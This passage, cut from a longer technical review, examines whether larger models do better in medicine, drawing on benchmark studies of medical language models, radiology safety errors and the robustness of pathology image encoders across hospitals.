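In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) of the Mayo Clinic used a measure that avoids this problem. They had each model answer with a single letter and recorded the probability it gave to every option. From these probabilities they calculated the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of a finding to a random case with it than to a random case without it. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't affect the score.

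They tested MedGemma 1.5 4B against two newer and much larger general models, without training any of them on the tasks.

| Task | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in chest CT reports | 0.934 | 0.942 | 0.992 |
| Findings in Spanish chest X-ray reports | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.989 |
| MRI safety of medical devices, from text | 0.615 | 0.854 | 0.762 |
| Position of lines and tubes on X-rays | 0.689 | 0.709 | 0.766 |
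| Findings on CT-RATE scans | 0.707 | 0.732 | 0.668 |
| Severity of motion blur on brain MRI | 0.821 | 0.589 | 0.709 |

MedGemma's 0.707 on CT-RATE is well above chance, so its probabilities contain information about the scans. The larger models were not clearly better or worse, since the test used only 100 scans and all three 95% intervals overlap. The smallest of the three was best by a wide margin on motion blur but far behind on device safety, which depends on general knowledge about products and materials.

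The seventh task was to name the type of MRI sequence. MedGemma scored 0.495, no better than guessing, even though it had just trained on 167,674 MRI examples. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.989. The method may partly explain MedGemma's low score. Erickson and Salehi turned reasoning off, tried only one prompt, and showed the models one slice at a time before averaging the results, whereas Google had trained MedGemma 1.5 on series of up to 85 slices.

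A high AUROC did not guarantee accurate answers. MedGemma had the highest AUROC on the blurred scans but labelled 92.7% of them "severe", whereas experts gave that label to 45%. On CT-RATE, 51.7% of its yes-or-no answers were right, whereas answering "no" to everything would have been right about 83% of the time. A hospital would have to set its own thresholds before using any of these probabilities.

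These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the three models also differ in generation, developer and medical training. Two other models in the study show how much scores can differ between models of similar size. The 3B model d1, built to choose among fixed options, is close to MedGemma in size but scored 0.30 higher on MRI sequences and 0.16 lower on lines and tubes. Clef, a version of Qwen3.8-27B with further training for the same kind of choice, scored 0.08 higher than Qwen3.8-27B on CT-RATE and 0.08 lower on motion blur, although the two also ran at different numerical precision.

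### Adapting 7B and 24B models to German medicine

Google's two MedGemma sizes had different medical training from the start, whereas Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained small and large models on the same medical text in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap between General-purpose and Specialized Language Models*. They filtered 7.3 million medical documents, about 5.1 billion words, out of a German web collection and trained three existing models on them for two passes. Continued pretraining can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so they then merged each trained model with its original by interpolating between their parameters. They call the adapted models DeFineMed.

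The scores are average accuracies on four German tests: three medical subjects from a multilingual version of MMLU, and 500 machine-translated MedQA questions.

| Starting model | Before | After continued pretraining | After merging | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 | +6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 | +6.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 | +3.0 |

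Qwen2.5 7B began 12.9 points behind the 24B model. After adaptation it was 6.7 points behind the unadapted 24B model, so Doll and colleagues can fairly say that adaptation nearly halved the gap. When both models were adapted, the gap shrank only to 9.7 points. A hospital choosing between a specialised 7B model and an off-the-shelf 24B model needs the 6.7-point figure. The 9.7-point figure better reflects the effect of size under the same medical training, though the original models still differ in developer and pretraining.

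The average also doesn't show how much the gap varied between datasets. On anatomy, the adapted Qwen model came within 1.5 points of the unadapted 24B model. On MedQA, it was 18.6 points behind before adaptation and 14.6 points behind after. MedGemma 1.5 likewise gained on the long exam questions but stayed well short of a larger model.

Both 7B models gained about twice as many points as the 24B model. The difference in gains between the two Mistral models is 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 if errors are independent, so it may be due to chance. The 24B model also had fewer errors to correct. Adaptation removed 13% of Mistral 7B's errors, 15% of Qwen2.5 7B's and 11% of the 24B model's, so the models differ much less in the share of errors removed than in points gained.

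The team also had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of written answers to medical questions. Qwen2.5 7B won 9% of its comparisons against the unadapted 24B model before adaptation and 31% after, a large improvement, though it still usually lost. The adapted 7B models also wrote longer answers, which may have influenced the judge. The adapted Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12.

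At 24B, the adapted model scored higher on the exams, but the judge preferred the original model's answers. Doll and colleagues suggest that their merging method or training settings, which they had not tuned for larger models, may explain the difference. If so, using the same settings at every size put the large model at a disadvantage, and part of the apparent benefit of small size came from how the models were trained and merged.

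## Sixty-one language models on medical benchmarks

The Colombian study covered four model families at two hospitals, too few to say whether larger models do better in general. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 language models, the newest from around January 2026, on 30 open medical benchmarks. It tested some models more than once, with different amounts of reasoning or numerical precision, making 71 configurations in all. It ran every configuration on the 19 benchmarks that a program can mark, such as licensing exams, medical codes and dosage-style calculations. It also ran twelve of them on the 11 open-ended benchmarks, which other language models graded.

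A high score on these benchmarks is weaker evidence than a high score at an unfamiliar hospital. Eight of the benchmarks come with training questions that developers may have used, and Google used those from three of them to train MedGemma. Medical exam scores also predict clinical performance only moderately. Across 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models, Kim and Yoon (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.59 between benchmark scores and clinical performance, well below the correlations between benchmarks.

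### Counting wins

The benchmarks use different measures, so Warner and colleagues rank models by win rate. On each benchmark d, a configuration m earns 1 for every other configuration it outscores, ½ for every tie and 0 for every loss. Dividing the total by the number of opponents gives w_d(m). The overall win rate weights each benchmark by the logarithm of its number of questions, N_d:

W(m) = Σ_d log(N_d) · w_d(m) / Σ_d log(N_d)

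The logarithm keeps the largest benchmarks from dominating. HEAD-QA v2, with 12,800 questions from Spanish professional exams, counts only about twice as much as M-ARC, which has 100.

A win rate ignores margins, so beating an opponent by 0.1 points counts the same as beating it by 40. It is also relative, so the average over all configurations is always 0.5, and a model's rate can change because the opponents or benchmarks changed. GPT-5.1 had a win rate of 0.640 in the later paper and 0.656 in an earlier release, Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, which had 46 models and 14 checkable benchmarks.

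The published win rates are close together. By the formula, the top configuration, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, won about two-thirds of its comparisons (0.663), and Gemma 3 4B, near the bottom, won about a third (0.321). A difference of 0.1 is therefore large.

### Averages by size class

| Class | Parameters | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Under 7B | 0.373 |
| Small | 7B to 19B | 0.455 |
| Medium | 20B to 40B | 0.502 |
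| Large | Over 40B, but able to run on one server | 0.546 |
| API | Not public | 0.645 |

The averages rise steadily, and Warner and colleagues conclude that larger models usually do better. However, the API class is weak evidence about the effect of size, because it contains five commercial models whose developers do not publish parameter counts. Their lead could come from size, data or later training.

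There are also exceptions among the models of known size. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a version trained to reason before it answers, had a win rate of 0.483, above the average for the Small class. The 14B and 30B Qwen3 reasoning models also beat the average of the class above them. Hermes 4 70B had the same 0.483 as Qwen3 4B Thinking, with more than 17 times as many parameters. (The paper's full list gives slightly different figures, 0.489 for the Qwen model and 0.485 for Hermes.)

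Two models of the same size from different developers can differ nearly as much as the averages for Tiny models (under 7B) and Large models (over 40B). In the full list, Qwen3 4B Thinking scores 0.168 higher than Gemma 3 4B, while the Tiny and Large averages are 0.173 apart.

The classes also mix models with different release dates. Qwen3 8B scored 0.502, about the same as the previous generation's Qwen2.5 32B at 0.500, although Qwen3 8B also had the advantage of reasoning. If one class contains more recent models or more reasoning models than another, the gap between their averages partly reflects those differences.

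The averages also depend on how we count and classify models. Eight of the 25 Medium configurations in the full list come from two versions of Qwen3 30B-A3B, each run at four levels of numerical precision. Counting each version once lowers the Medium average from about 0.51 to 0.50. Classifying models by the number of parameters they use for each token would move Qwen3 30B-A3B to the Tiny class.

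### Sizes within one family

Comparing models from the same family removes some of these differences. These are win rates on the 19 checkable benchmarks:

| Family and type | Win rates by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, reasoning | 4B: 0.489, 8B: 0.502, 14B: 0.537, 30B: 0.559, 235B: 0.603 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 0.321, 12B: 0.438, 27B: 0.461 |
| Ministral 3, instruction-tuned | 3B: 0.393, 8B: 0.444, 14B: 0.476 |
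| Ministral 3, reasoning | 3B: 0.374, 8B: 0.438, 14B: 0.481 |
| gpt-oss, low reasoning effort | 20B: 0.482, 120B: 0.552 |
| gpt-oss, high reasoning effort | 20B: 0.536, 120B: 0.587 |
| DASD | 4B: 0.453, 30B: 0.408 |

Ten families in the full list have at least two sizes from one generation, and in nine of them the largest model has a higher win rate than the smallest. This is good evidence that larger released models tend to score higher on medical benchmarks. It doesn't show why, because training recipes also differ within these families.

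Gemma 3's win rate, for example, rises by 0.117 from 4B to 12B but by only 0.023 from 12B to 27B. Google trained the 12B model on three times as many tokens as the 4B model, but the 27B model on only 17% more than the 12B. The larger gain therefore coincides with the larger increase in data, but diminishing returns to size would produce the same pattern.

The original Qwen3 models were pretrained on equal amounts of data, and the smaller ones were then trained by distillation, but this series also mixes releases. Sophont labels the 4B, 30B and 235B models as coming from the later 2507 release, but gives the 8B and 14B models no such label. The 2507 version of the 4B model was much stronger than the original on general exams, so the small gain from 4B to 8B (0.013) probably understates what doubling the size would add within one release. Scores still rise with size among the three 2507 models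 and between the other two.

Ministral 3 shows that the effect of later training can depend on model size. The reasoning version scores 0.019 below the instruction-tuned version at 3B and 0.006 below it at 8B, but 0.005 above it at 14B. Warner and colleagues cannot tell from their results why reasoning training did so little for this family, but they suggest several possible reasons, including forgetting and too little training. The differences are small and reported without intervals, but Sophont's earlier release has the same pattern, with the reasoning version behind by 0.053 at 3B and no longer behind at 14B.

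OpenAI's gpt-oss models have adjustable reasoning effort, which allows a cleaner comparison because the parameters stay fixed while the effort changes. The gap between the 20B and 120B models is 0.070 at low effort, 0.057 at medium and 0.050 at high. More reasoning helped the smaller model more, as it did for general Gemma models on the Israeli board questions. The 120B model uses about 5 billion parameters per token and the 20B model about 4 billion, so the larger model's advantage can't come mainly from more computation per token. It may come from having more parameters in total, or from differences in training.

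In the DASD family, unlike the others, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one. The 30B model reached the 32,000-token limit in 8% of evaluations, while the 4B model did so in no more than 1%. Responses cut off before giving an answer count as wrong, so part of the 30B model's deficit may not reflect weaker medical ability.

A model with a higher overall win rate can also do worse on a single benchmark. Qwen3 235B is well ahead of Qwen3 30B on both main sets of benchmarks, but the 30B model did significantly better on MedAgentBench, where a model looks up information and places orders in a simulated record system. The 30B model solved 70 tasks that the 235B model missed. In 51 of them, the 235B model referenced the patient incorrectly, which looks more like one recurring fault in using the record system than a lack of medical knowledge. Warner and colleagues recommend averaging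 several runs because the test has only 300 tasks.

### Floors and ceilings

The size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Large models | Tiny models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedConceptsQA Easy (medical codes) | 0.945 | 0.414 | 0.531 |
| LongHealth (two tasks on long patient records) | 0.87 | 0.57 to 0.70 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | About 0.29 | About 0.15 | 0.14 |

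Warner and colleagues infer that size matters most for tasks that current models can handle and brings diminishing returns on extremely difficult ones. But strong and weak models can also score alike because a test is so hard that both score close to guessing (a floor effect) or so easy that both score close to the maximum (a ceiling effect).

A simple formula from the theory of testing makes this concrete. If a model has ability a, a test has difficulty b, and a guess is right with probability g, then

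score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose that questions have ten options, so g = 0.10, and that a small model has ability 0 and a large one ability 2. Their scores on three tests would be:

| Test | Small model | Large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −3) | 95.7% | 99.4% | 3.7 points |
| Medium (b = 1) | 34.2% | 75.8% | 41.6 points |
| Hard (b = 5) | 10.6% | 14.3% | 3.7 points |

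The large model has the same advantage in ability throughout, yet the gap in scores changes more than tenfold.

This can seriously distort comparisons of transfer loss between models of different sizes. If the in-domain test is easy and the external test is medium, the small model loses 61.5 points and the large model 23.6. If the in-domain test is medium and the external test is hard, the small model loses 23.6 points and the large model 61.5. From the same two models, researchers would conclude that larger models are far more robust in the first case and far less robust in the second. Comparing losses across sizes therefore requires considering how difficult each test was and where the scores lay between floor and ceiling.

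Guessing alone scores about 0.10 on MedXpertQA, which could explain the small gap between Large and Tiny models. Removing the answers that guessing would get right leaves (0.29 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.21 for Large models and 0.06 for Tiny ones. After this correction, Large models have roughly four or five times the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones).

On MedConceptsQA Easy, Large models have about 24 times the odds, and correcting for guesses would raise that figure further. The guessing floor therefore explains some of the difference between the benchmarks, but probably not all of it. The content of the questions is another likely reason. Matching a medical code to its description, as MedConceptsQA requires, depends mostly on memory, and the larger Gemma 3 model's advantage also stood out in factual recall.

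The highest achievable score may be below 100%. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found MedQA questions that refer to a missing photograph or heart tracing, and a MedMCQA question whose four options were just the letters A to D. Models near the highest achievable score will have similar scores, whatever their size.

### Reading X-ray reports with 32B or 72B

On a narrower task, a larger model may not be worth its cost. Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) needed a model to find sentences that compare a patient's X-ray with an earlier one and to label the change as improved, worsened or absent. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, they compared five models, including Qwen2.5 32B and 72B, on 1,975 sentences from 500 reports.

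They chose the 32B model for its performance and efficiency, and used it to label another 95,169 reports. Their method reached an F1 of 94.0% for finding the sentences and 83.8% for labelling the change, compared with 82.7% and 78.5% for existing methods. A larger model could improve only a little on 94.0%, particularly since the human labels may also contain errors.

The choice suits this labelling job because the test reports are a random sample of the public collection that the team then labelled, so the results should apply fairly directly to the rest of it. They are weaker evidence about a hospital whose radiologists write differently. The 72B model could be equally good on familiar wording and still miss fewer unusual phrases, as the larger models did in Antioquia.

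### The order of the options

Changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question shouldn't change a model's answer. Warner and colleagues ran most of the multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled, and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest scores. This difference tended to be larger for smaller models. If smaller models depend more on the layout of a question, they may also perform worse when another hospital presents the same information differently.

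Some of the variation is chance, however, because these models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. On the 100 questions of M-ARC, Grok 4's scores differed by 0.11 when the team shuffled the options but by only 0.02 when it repeated one order, so a top-ranked model can be sensitive to order. For GPT-5.1, the differences were 0.05 and 0.03. The team describes this check only for three leading commercial models, so it is unclear how much of the small models' variation comes from order.

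A related test used Medbullets, a set of clinical questions that exists in versions with four and five options. Adding a wrong option lowered scores more for smaller models, which Warner and colleagues describe as distractibility. Guessing alone would cause some of this. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest. Moving from four options to five lowers its expected score by

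(1 − k)(1/4 − 1/5) = 0.05(1 − k)

A model that can answer 40% of the questions without guessing would lose 3 points, and one that can answer 90% would lose half a point, even if neither was distracted.

### Harmful errors in radiology

Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, although some wrong answers could injure a patient and others would make little difference. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, therefore had a radiologist label the options for 200 text-based radiology questions. A second radiologist, who could not see those labels, repeated the work. The labels define three kinds of wrong answer:

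- High-risk error: acting on the answer could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.
- Unsafe answer: the answer directly supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. This is a stricter subset of high-risk errors.
- Contradiction: the answer conflicts with the evidence that a clinician wrote for the question.

The team also counted dangerous overconfidence, meaning a high-risk or unsafe answer that the model gave consistently when asked the same question many times. They call the framework SaFE-Scale. They tested 34 models from seven families, with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, under six conditions. These are average results for five of them:

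| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | Share of errors that were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Clean evidence with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |

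Clean evidence is a short explanation by a clinician who knew the correct answer. No hospital could supply this in practice, and Wind and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. The last column suggests that it improved safety by preventing errors in general. Total errors and high-risk errors both fell by about 78%, so the remaining errors were about as likely to be high-risk as before.

Comparing the two kinds of search gives better evidence that a more accurate system can be less safe. The multi-step search was 2.1 points more accurate than the single search, but it made slightly more high-risk errors and had a noticeably higher rate of dangerous overconfidence. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would choose the less safe search.

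Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depended more on the condition than on scale. They attribute 45% of the variation in high-risk errors to the condition and 8% to the model family. For accuracy, the figures are 43% and 9%. But a family includes models of different sizes. Differences between a small and a large Qwen model, for example, fall within the remaining variation, which is about half the total, so we can't tell from these figures whether size matters less than the condition.

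The figure for condition also depends heavily on the two conditions that include the clean evidence. Without them, average accuracy ranges only from 73.5% to 78.1%, and the variance between the condition averages falls by about 95%. This range includes the sixth condition, which filled the model's context with retrieved passages and scored 74.0%. The choice of condition therefore made a much smaller difference to average accuracy among the options that a hospital could use.

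The distribution of errors across questions is more informative about the limits of size. When the models received only the question, the 15 questions with the most high-risk errors had high-risk error rates between 52.9% and 97.1%. Those 15 account for at least a third of all high-risk errors in that condition. At the highest rate, 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk answer, so large models erred as well as small ones. At the lowest, 18 did, and those could in principle be the 18 smallest.

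## Image encoders on scans and pathology slides

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content should get similar embeddings. Gemma 3 and MedGemma each contain an encoder, but researchers also use encoders on their own to classify scans, outline organs or find tumours on tissue slides.

Researchers usually test an encoder by freezing it (leaving its parameters unchanged) and training a much smaller model, called a head, on its embeddings. If the head is a single linear layer, the test is called linear probing. A simpler test, k nearest neighbours (k-NN), requires no training. It labels each picture by a vote among the k pictures with the most similar embeddings.

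Frozen encoders get no tuning at any size, which avoids a problem in earlier comparisons. In the HIV study, Ma and colleagues fully fine-tuned the small models but used LoRA on the large ones. The heads can still differ in size, because larger encoders usually produce longer embeddings. DINOv3-S represents an image with 384 numbers and DINOv3-L with 1,024, so a linear head for 14 chest X-ray findings has 5,390 adjustable parameters with the small encoder and 14,350 with the large one.

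The encoder and the head also have separate training data. Below, a test counts as external if its hospitals supplied no training data for the head, even if the encoder saw their images in pretraining.

### DINOv3 at three sizes

DINOv3 is a family of encoders that Meta trained on 1.7 billion ordinary images. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes on medical images, keeping the encoders frozen throughout. The sizes, S, B and L, have about 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. The table gives some of their results. Dice, like IoU, measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the correct one.

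| Task | Measure | S | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 findings on chest X-rays (NIH-14) | AUROC | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.787 |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays (RSNA) | AUROC | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| 18 findings on chest CT (CT-RATE) | AUROC | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.791 |
| Findings in capsule endoscopy | Accuracy | 76.4 | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| Phases of an operation, from video | Accuracy | 76.2 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
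| Outlining surgical instruments by type | IoU | 39.9 | 46.4 | 64.0 |
| Outlining organs and tumours on CT and MRI | Dice | 69.0 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Outlining head and neck tumours on PET/CT | Dice | 40.1 | 39.5 | 30.9 |
| Aligning two MRI scans of a beating heart | Dice | 0.748 | 0.759 | 0.748 |
| Separating neurons in electron microscopy (AC3/4) | Error (lower is better) | 8.97 | 5.08 | 2.77 |

(The CT and MRI row is the average of ten tasks. Liu and colleagues print averages of 71.3 for B and 71.0 for L, which do not match their own task scores.)

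L did best on five of the ten tasks, B on four and S on one. Many of the differences are too small to matter. On NIH-14, a model 14 times the size scored 0.008 higher, and all three sizes did best at 512 × 512 pixels and worse at higher resolutions.

DINOv3 L did much better than S on two tasks that depend on fine outlines. It scored 24 points higher on surgical instruments, and its error on neurons was less than a third of S's. But no DINOv3 model did well on neurons, and even L's error was three times that of the best specialised method. On PET/CT, which shows metabolic activity as well as anatomy, L did clearly worse than S.

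In almost all these tests, the head was trained and tested on cases from the same dataset. The exception is tumour detection on lymph-node slides, where Liu and colleagues trained heads on Camelyon16 and tested them on 324 Camelyon17 slides from hospitals that had not contributed to Camelyon16. Accuracy fell from 0.847 to 0.761 with S and from 0.800 to 0.710 with B. B, the larger encoder, was less accurate on both tests and lost about as much accuracy as S on the new hospitals' slides.

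These losses look different from those of the Colombian language models, which missed mentions at the new hospital. With S, recall rose from 0.68 to 0.89 and precision fell from 0.90 to 0.59, so the head labelled far more slides as tumour at the new hospitals. Adjusting its threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy without changing the encoder.

An encoder's training data mattered much more than increasing its size from S to B. UNI, an encoder pretrained on pathology slides, scored 0.951 on Camelyon16 and 0.937 at the unseen hospitals.

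### One teacher for every size

Meta trained its largest DINOv3 model, with 7 billion parameters, and then distilled the smaller models, including S, B and L, from it. Because S, B and L share a teacher, comparing them avoids the main problem with Gemma 3, whose larger models were trained on much more data.

But because the students were distilled, the comparison measures how much of one teacher's ability each student retained, rather than how well each size would have learned on its own. As with Gemma 3, distillation may have helped some sizes more than others, so size could still matter more among encoders trained without a teacher, even though the differences on chest X-rays were small here.

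Liu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 does poorly on PET because it was trained on ordinary photographs, which show structure and shape but not metabolism. If so, the teacher probably has the same problem, and a larger student could not learn better PET features from it. Liu and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 does not consistently follow scaling laws in medicine, because they found no consistent benefit from size among frozen students of one teacher, from 21 to 300 million parameters. Further pretraining, for example on chest X-rays, could change how these models rank.

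### Same tissue or same hospital

Pathology slides are so large that encoders process them in small patches. Each patch carries traces of the hospital's staining and scanning as well as signs of disease. If one hospital supplied most of the tumour patches for training, a classification head could learn to recognise that hospital's stain instead of the tumour. It would do well on slides from the training hospitals but fail on slides from elsewhere.

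de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this risk directly from the embeddings. They took 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five medical centres and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch. Their robustness index is

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts added up over all the patches. A value below 1 means that the embeddings group patches by centre more strongly than by cancer type. Of ten encoders, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier could identify the centre from UNI's embeddings with 95.6% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 71.3%.

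The centre also affected the errors. When a k-NN classifier chose the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from the same centre as the patch, compared with about 20% expected by chance with five centres.

The original index has a flaw: neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre count in the numerator and the denominator, although they cannot show which of the two brought the patches together. PathoROB, a later benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, leaves these neighbours out. It covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and counts only two kinds of neighbour:

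- Matches (M): the same tissue class, from a different hospital.
- Distractors (D): a different tissue class, from the same hospital.

The new index is M / (M + D), again with counts summed over all patches. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means matches and distractors are equally common. Suppose a tumour patch has 11 neighbours: seven tumour patches from its own hospital, three tumour patches from other hospitals, and one normal patch from its own hospital. The original index for this patch would be 10/8 = 1.25, and the new one would be 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

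*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports PathoROB scores for ten encoders before fine-tuning. Averaged over the three PathoROB datasets, GenBio-PathFM scored highest at 0.886, followed by Virchow2 (0.858), H0-mini (0.814) and H-Optimus-0 (0.811). Phikon and Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.476 and 0.469. Scores differed most on Camelyon, where Phikon-v2 scored 0.019, meaning that almost all its informative neighbours were distractors.

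### Patches that the index leaves out

The new index leaves out any patch that has no matches or distractors among its nearest neighbours. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that only 10% to 46% of the Camelyon patches contributed, depending on the encoder. They used 11 neighbours, but the first match or distractor typically appeared at about rank 149 out of 20,400. Two encoders' scores can therefore be based on quite different sets of patches.

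Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), keeps searching until it finds the five nearest matches and the five nearest distractors for every patch. It then compares the average distance to each group and gives the patch a score between −1 and 1. A positive score means the matches are closer.

On Camelyon, the median CRoMa ranged from 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH to −0.44 for Hibou-L. The 20 pathology encoders ranked in nearly the same order as they did on the index (ρ = 0.95), so the missing patches seem not to have distorted the order much. Virchow2 and CONCH had equal medians, but CONCH did badly on more patches, with non-positive scores on 23% compared with 13% for Virchow2. For Hibou-L, the figure was 99%.

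A robust encoder can still be inaccurate. Grisi and colleagues also tested DINOv2-B, a small encoder trained on ordinary images. Its median of 0.05 was slightly above that of UNI2-h, a much larger pathology encoder, but it was the least accurate of all 21 encoders at distinguishing tumour from normal tissue with k-NN. As with transfer loss, a less accurate model can have less performance to lose.

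### Relatives of different sizes

Several of the encoders in the CRoMa study are related. The scores below are all for Camelyon.

| Pair | Main known changes | Robustness index | Median CRoMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI → UNI2-h | About 300M → 680M parameters, 100,000 → 350,000 slides | 0.108 → 0.515 | −0.03 → 0.04 |
| Hibou-B → Hibou-L | About 86M → 300M parameters | 0.057 → 0.013 | −0.09 → −0.44 |
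| Phikon → Phikon-v2 | About 86M → 300M parameters, more slides | 0.009 → 0.019 | −0.20 → −0.21 |
| Virchow → Virchow2 | Same size, more slides, new recipe | 0.751 → 0.806 | 0.16 → 0.20 |
| H-Optimus-0 → H0-mini | About 1.1B → 86M parameters, distillation | 0.659 → 0.741 | 0.05 → 0.17 |

UNI2-h is more robust than UNI, but its developers changed both the model size and the training data. The improvement is also larger on the index than on CRoMa. The index is calculated from only about 10% of patches for UNI and 13% for UNI2-h, so CRoMa is probably the better measure here.

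In the Hibou family, the larger encoder was much less robust, although the two encoders were equally good at telling tumour from normal tissue. The extra parameters may have captured more of the differences between hospitals. Phikon-v2 is also larger than Phikon but no more robust, and it was clearly worse on the original index (0.74 against 0.84).

Virchow2 improved on Virchow with no increase in size, so the improvement must come from the new data or training recipe. Its developers also trained a larger version, Virchow2G. Comparing Virchow2 with Virchow2G would be a better test of size, but none of these robustness rankings includes the larger model.

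H0-mini was distilled from H-Optimus-0. It has about one-thirteenth as many parameters but scores higher on both measures. On the full PathoROB average the two are almost equal, at 0.814 and 0.811. A small encoder can therefore be as robust as a large one, but because H0-mini was also trained differently, we cannot infer from its scores how robust an encoder of that size would have been without a teacher.

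### Twelve encoders and a plateau

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) looked for an effect of size across twelve pathology encoders ranging from about 80 million to over a billion parameters. They froze each encoder and trained linear heads on four sets of patches.

The first test used eleven kinds of image alteration, including noise, blur and changes of stain, each increased in strength step by step. The correlation between encoder size and AUROC averaged over all strengths was between 0.15 and 0.55, depending on the dataset. Scores improved somewhat from small to mid-sized encoders and levelled off beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters.

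This average is closer to an external score than to a transfer loss. An encoder whose AUROC falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.75 averages 0.85, so it ranks above one that stays at 0.80, even though the second loses nothing.

In the second test, they clustered the patches in each dataset by embedding similarity and kept whole clusters out of training, so the test patches were unlike the training patches. Average AUROC fell by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on another. Model size was weakly correlated with the score (ρ = 0.22, P = .096).

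Yajnik and colleagues also describe a slight decline beyond 600 million parameters, but the evidence for it is weak. Their estimated slope is −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0, so the data are compatible with no decline. Only three encoders have more than a billion parameters, and two of them, H-Optimus-0 and H-Optimus-1, come from the same developer. If these three have weaker training recipes, the plateau would be poor evidence about the effect of size.

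Artificial changes don't reproduce a move between hospitals very well either. Phikon-v2 was among the best encoders in the first test, yet its embeddings of Camelyon patches group almost completely by hospital. Withholding a cluster is a more realistic test, but the clusters come from the same dataset and may reflect tissue type more than hospital.

### Do more slides help?

Two studies from September 2026 seem to disagree on whether more pretraining data makes encoders robust. In Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, the diagnostics company Caris Life Sciences introduces an encoder of its own with 1.1 billion parameters. The report compares HERO with six public encoders on PathoROB:

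| Encoder | Approximate parameters | Pretraining slides | Average robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 300M | 60,000 | 0.469 |
| UNI | 300M | 100,000 | 0.598 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1.1B | 171,000 | 0.630 |
| UNI2-h | 680M | 350,000 | 0.757 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 1.1B | 1,000,000 | 0.814 |
| Virchow2 | 630M | 3,100,000 | 0.861 |
| HERO | 1.1B | 575,000 | 0.892 |

Among the six public encoders, the index rises with every increase in the number of slides. A line fitted to the six rises by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in slides. The index rises less consistently with parameter count, as the highest-scoring encoder has fewer parameters than those ranked second and fourth.

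However, that line predicts only 0.74 for HERO. Li and colleagues suggest that HERO does better because of a varied archive, a stronger training method and patch selection that limits common tissue patterns. They did not test the archive or the selection separately, and they say their comparison cannot isolate any one cause.

Midnight-12k, which is not among the six, fits the line even less well. Its developers pretrained it on about 12,000 slides, for which the line predicts about 0.37, but Filiot and colleagues report 0.759, the same as UNI2-h to two decimals. Familiarity with the test data may explain part of this result, because Midnight-12k was trained only on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that also supplies one of the PathoROB datasets. But it also beat Prov-GigaPath on Camelyon, 0.478 to 0.382, after pretraining on far fewer slides.

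The other study, *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026), uses a benchmark called MOSAIC. Each test has three patches: a reference, a patch of the same tissue class from another institution, and a patch of a different class from the reference's institution. An encoder is right if it places the reference closer to the patch of the same class than to the patch from the same institution. Guessing would be right half the time.

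Five pathology encoders scored as follows on comparisons between institutions:

| Encoder | Camelyon16 | TCGA | BEETLE (breast cancer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 61% | 31% | 56% |
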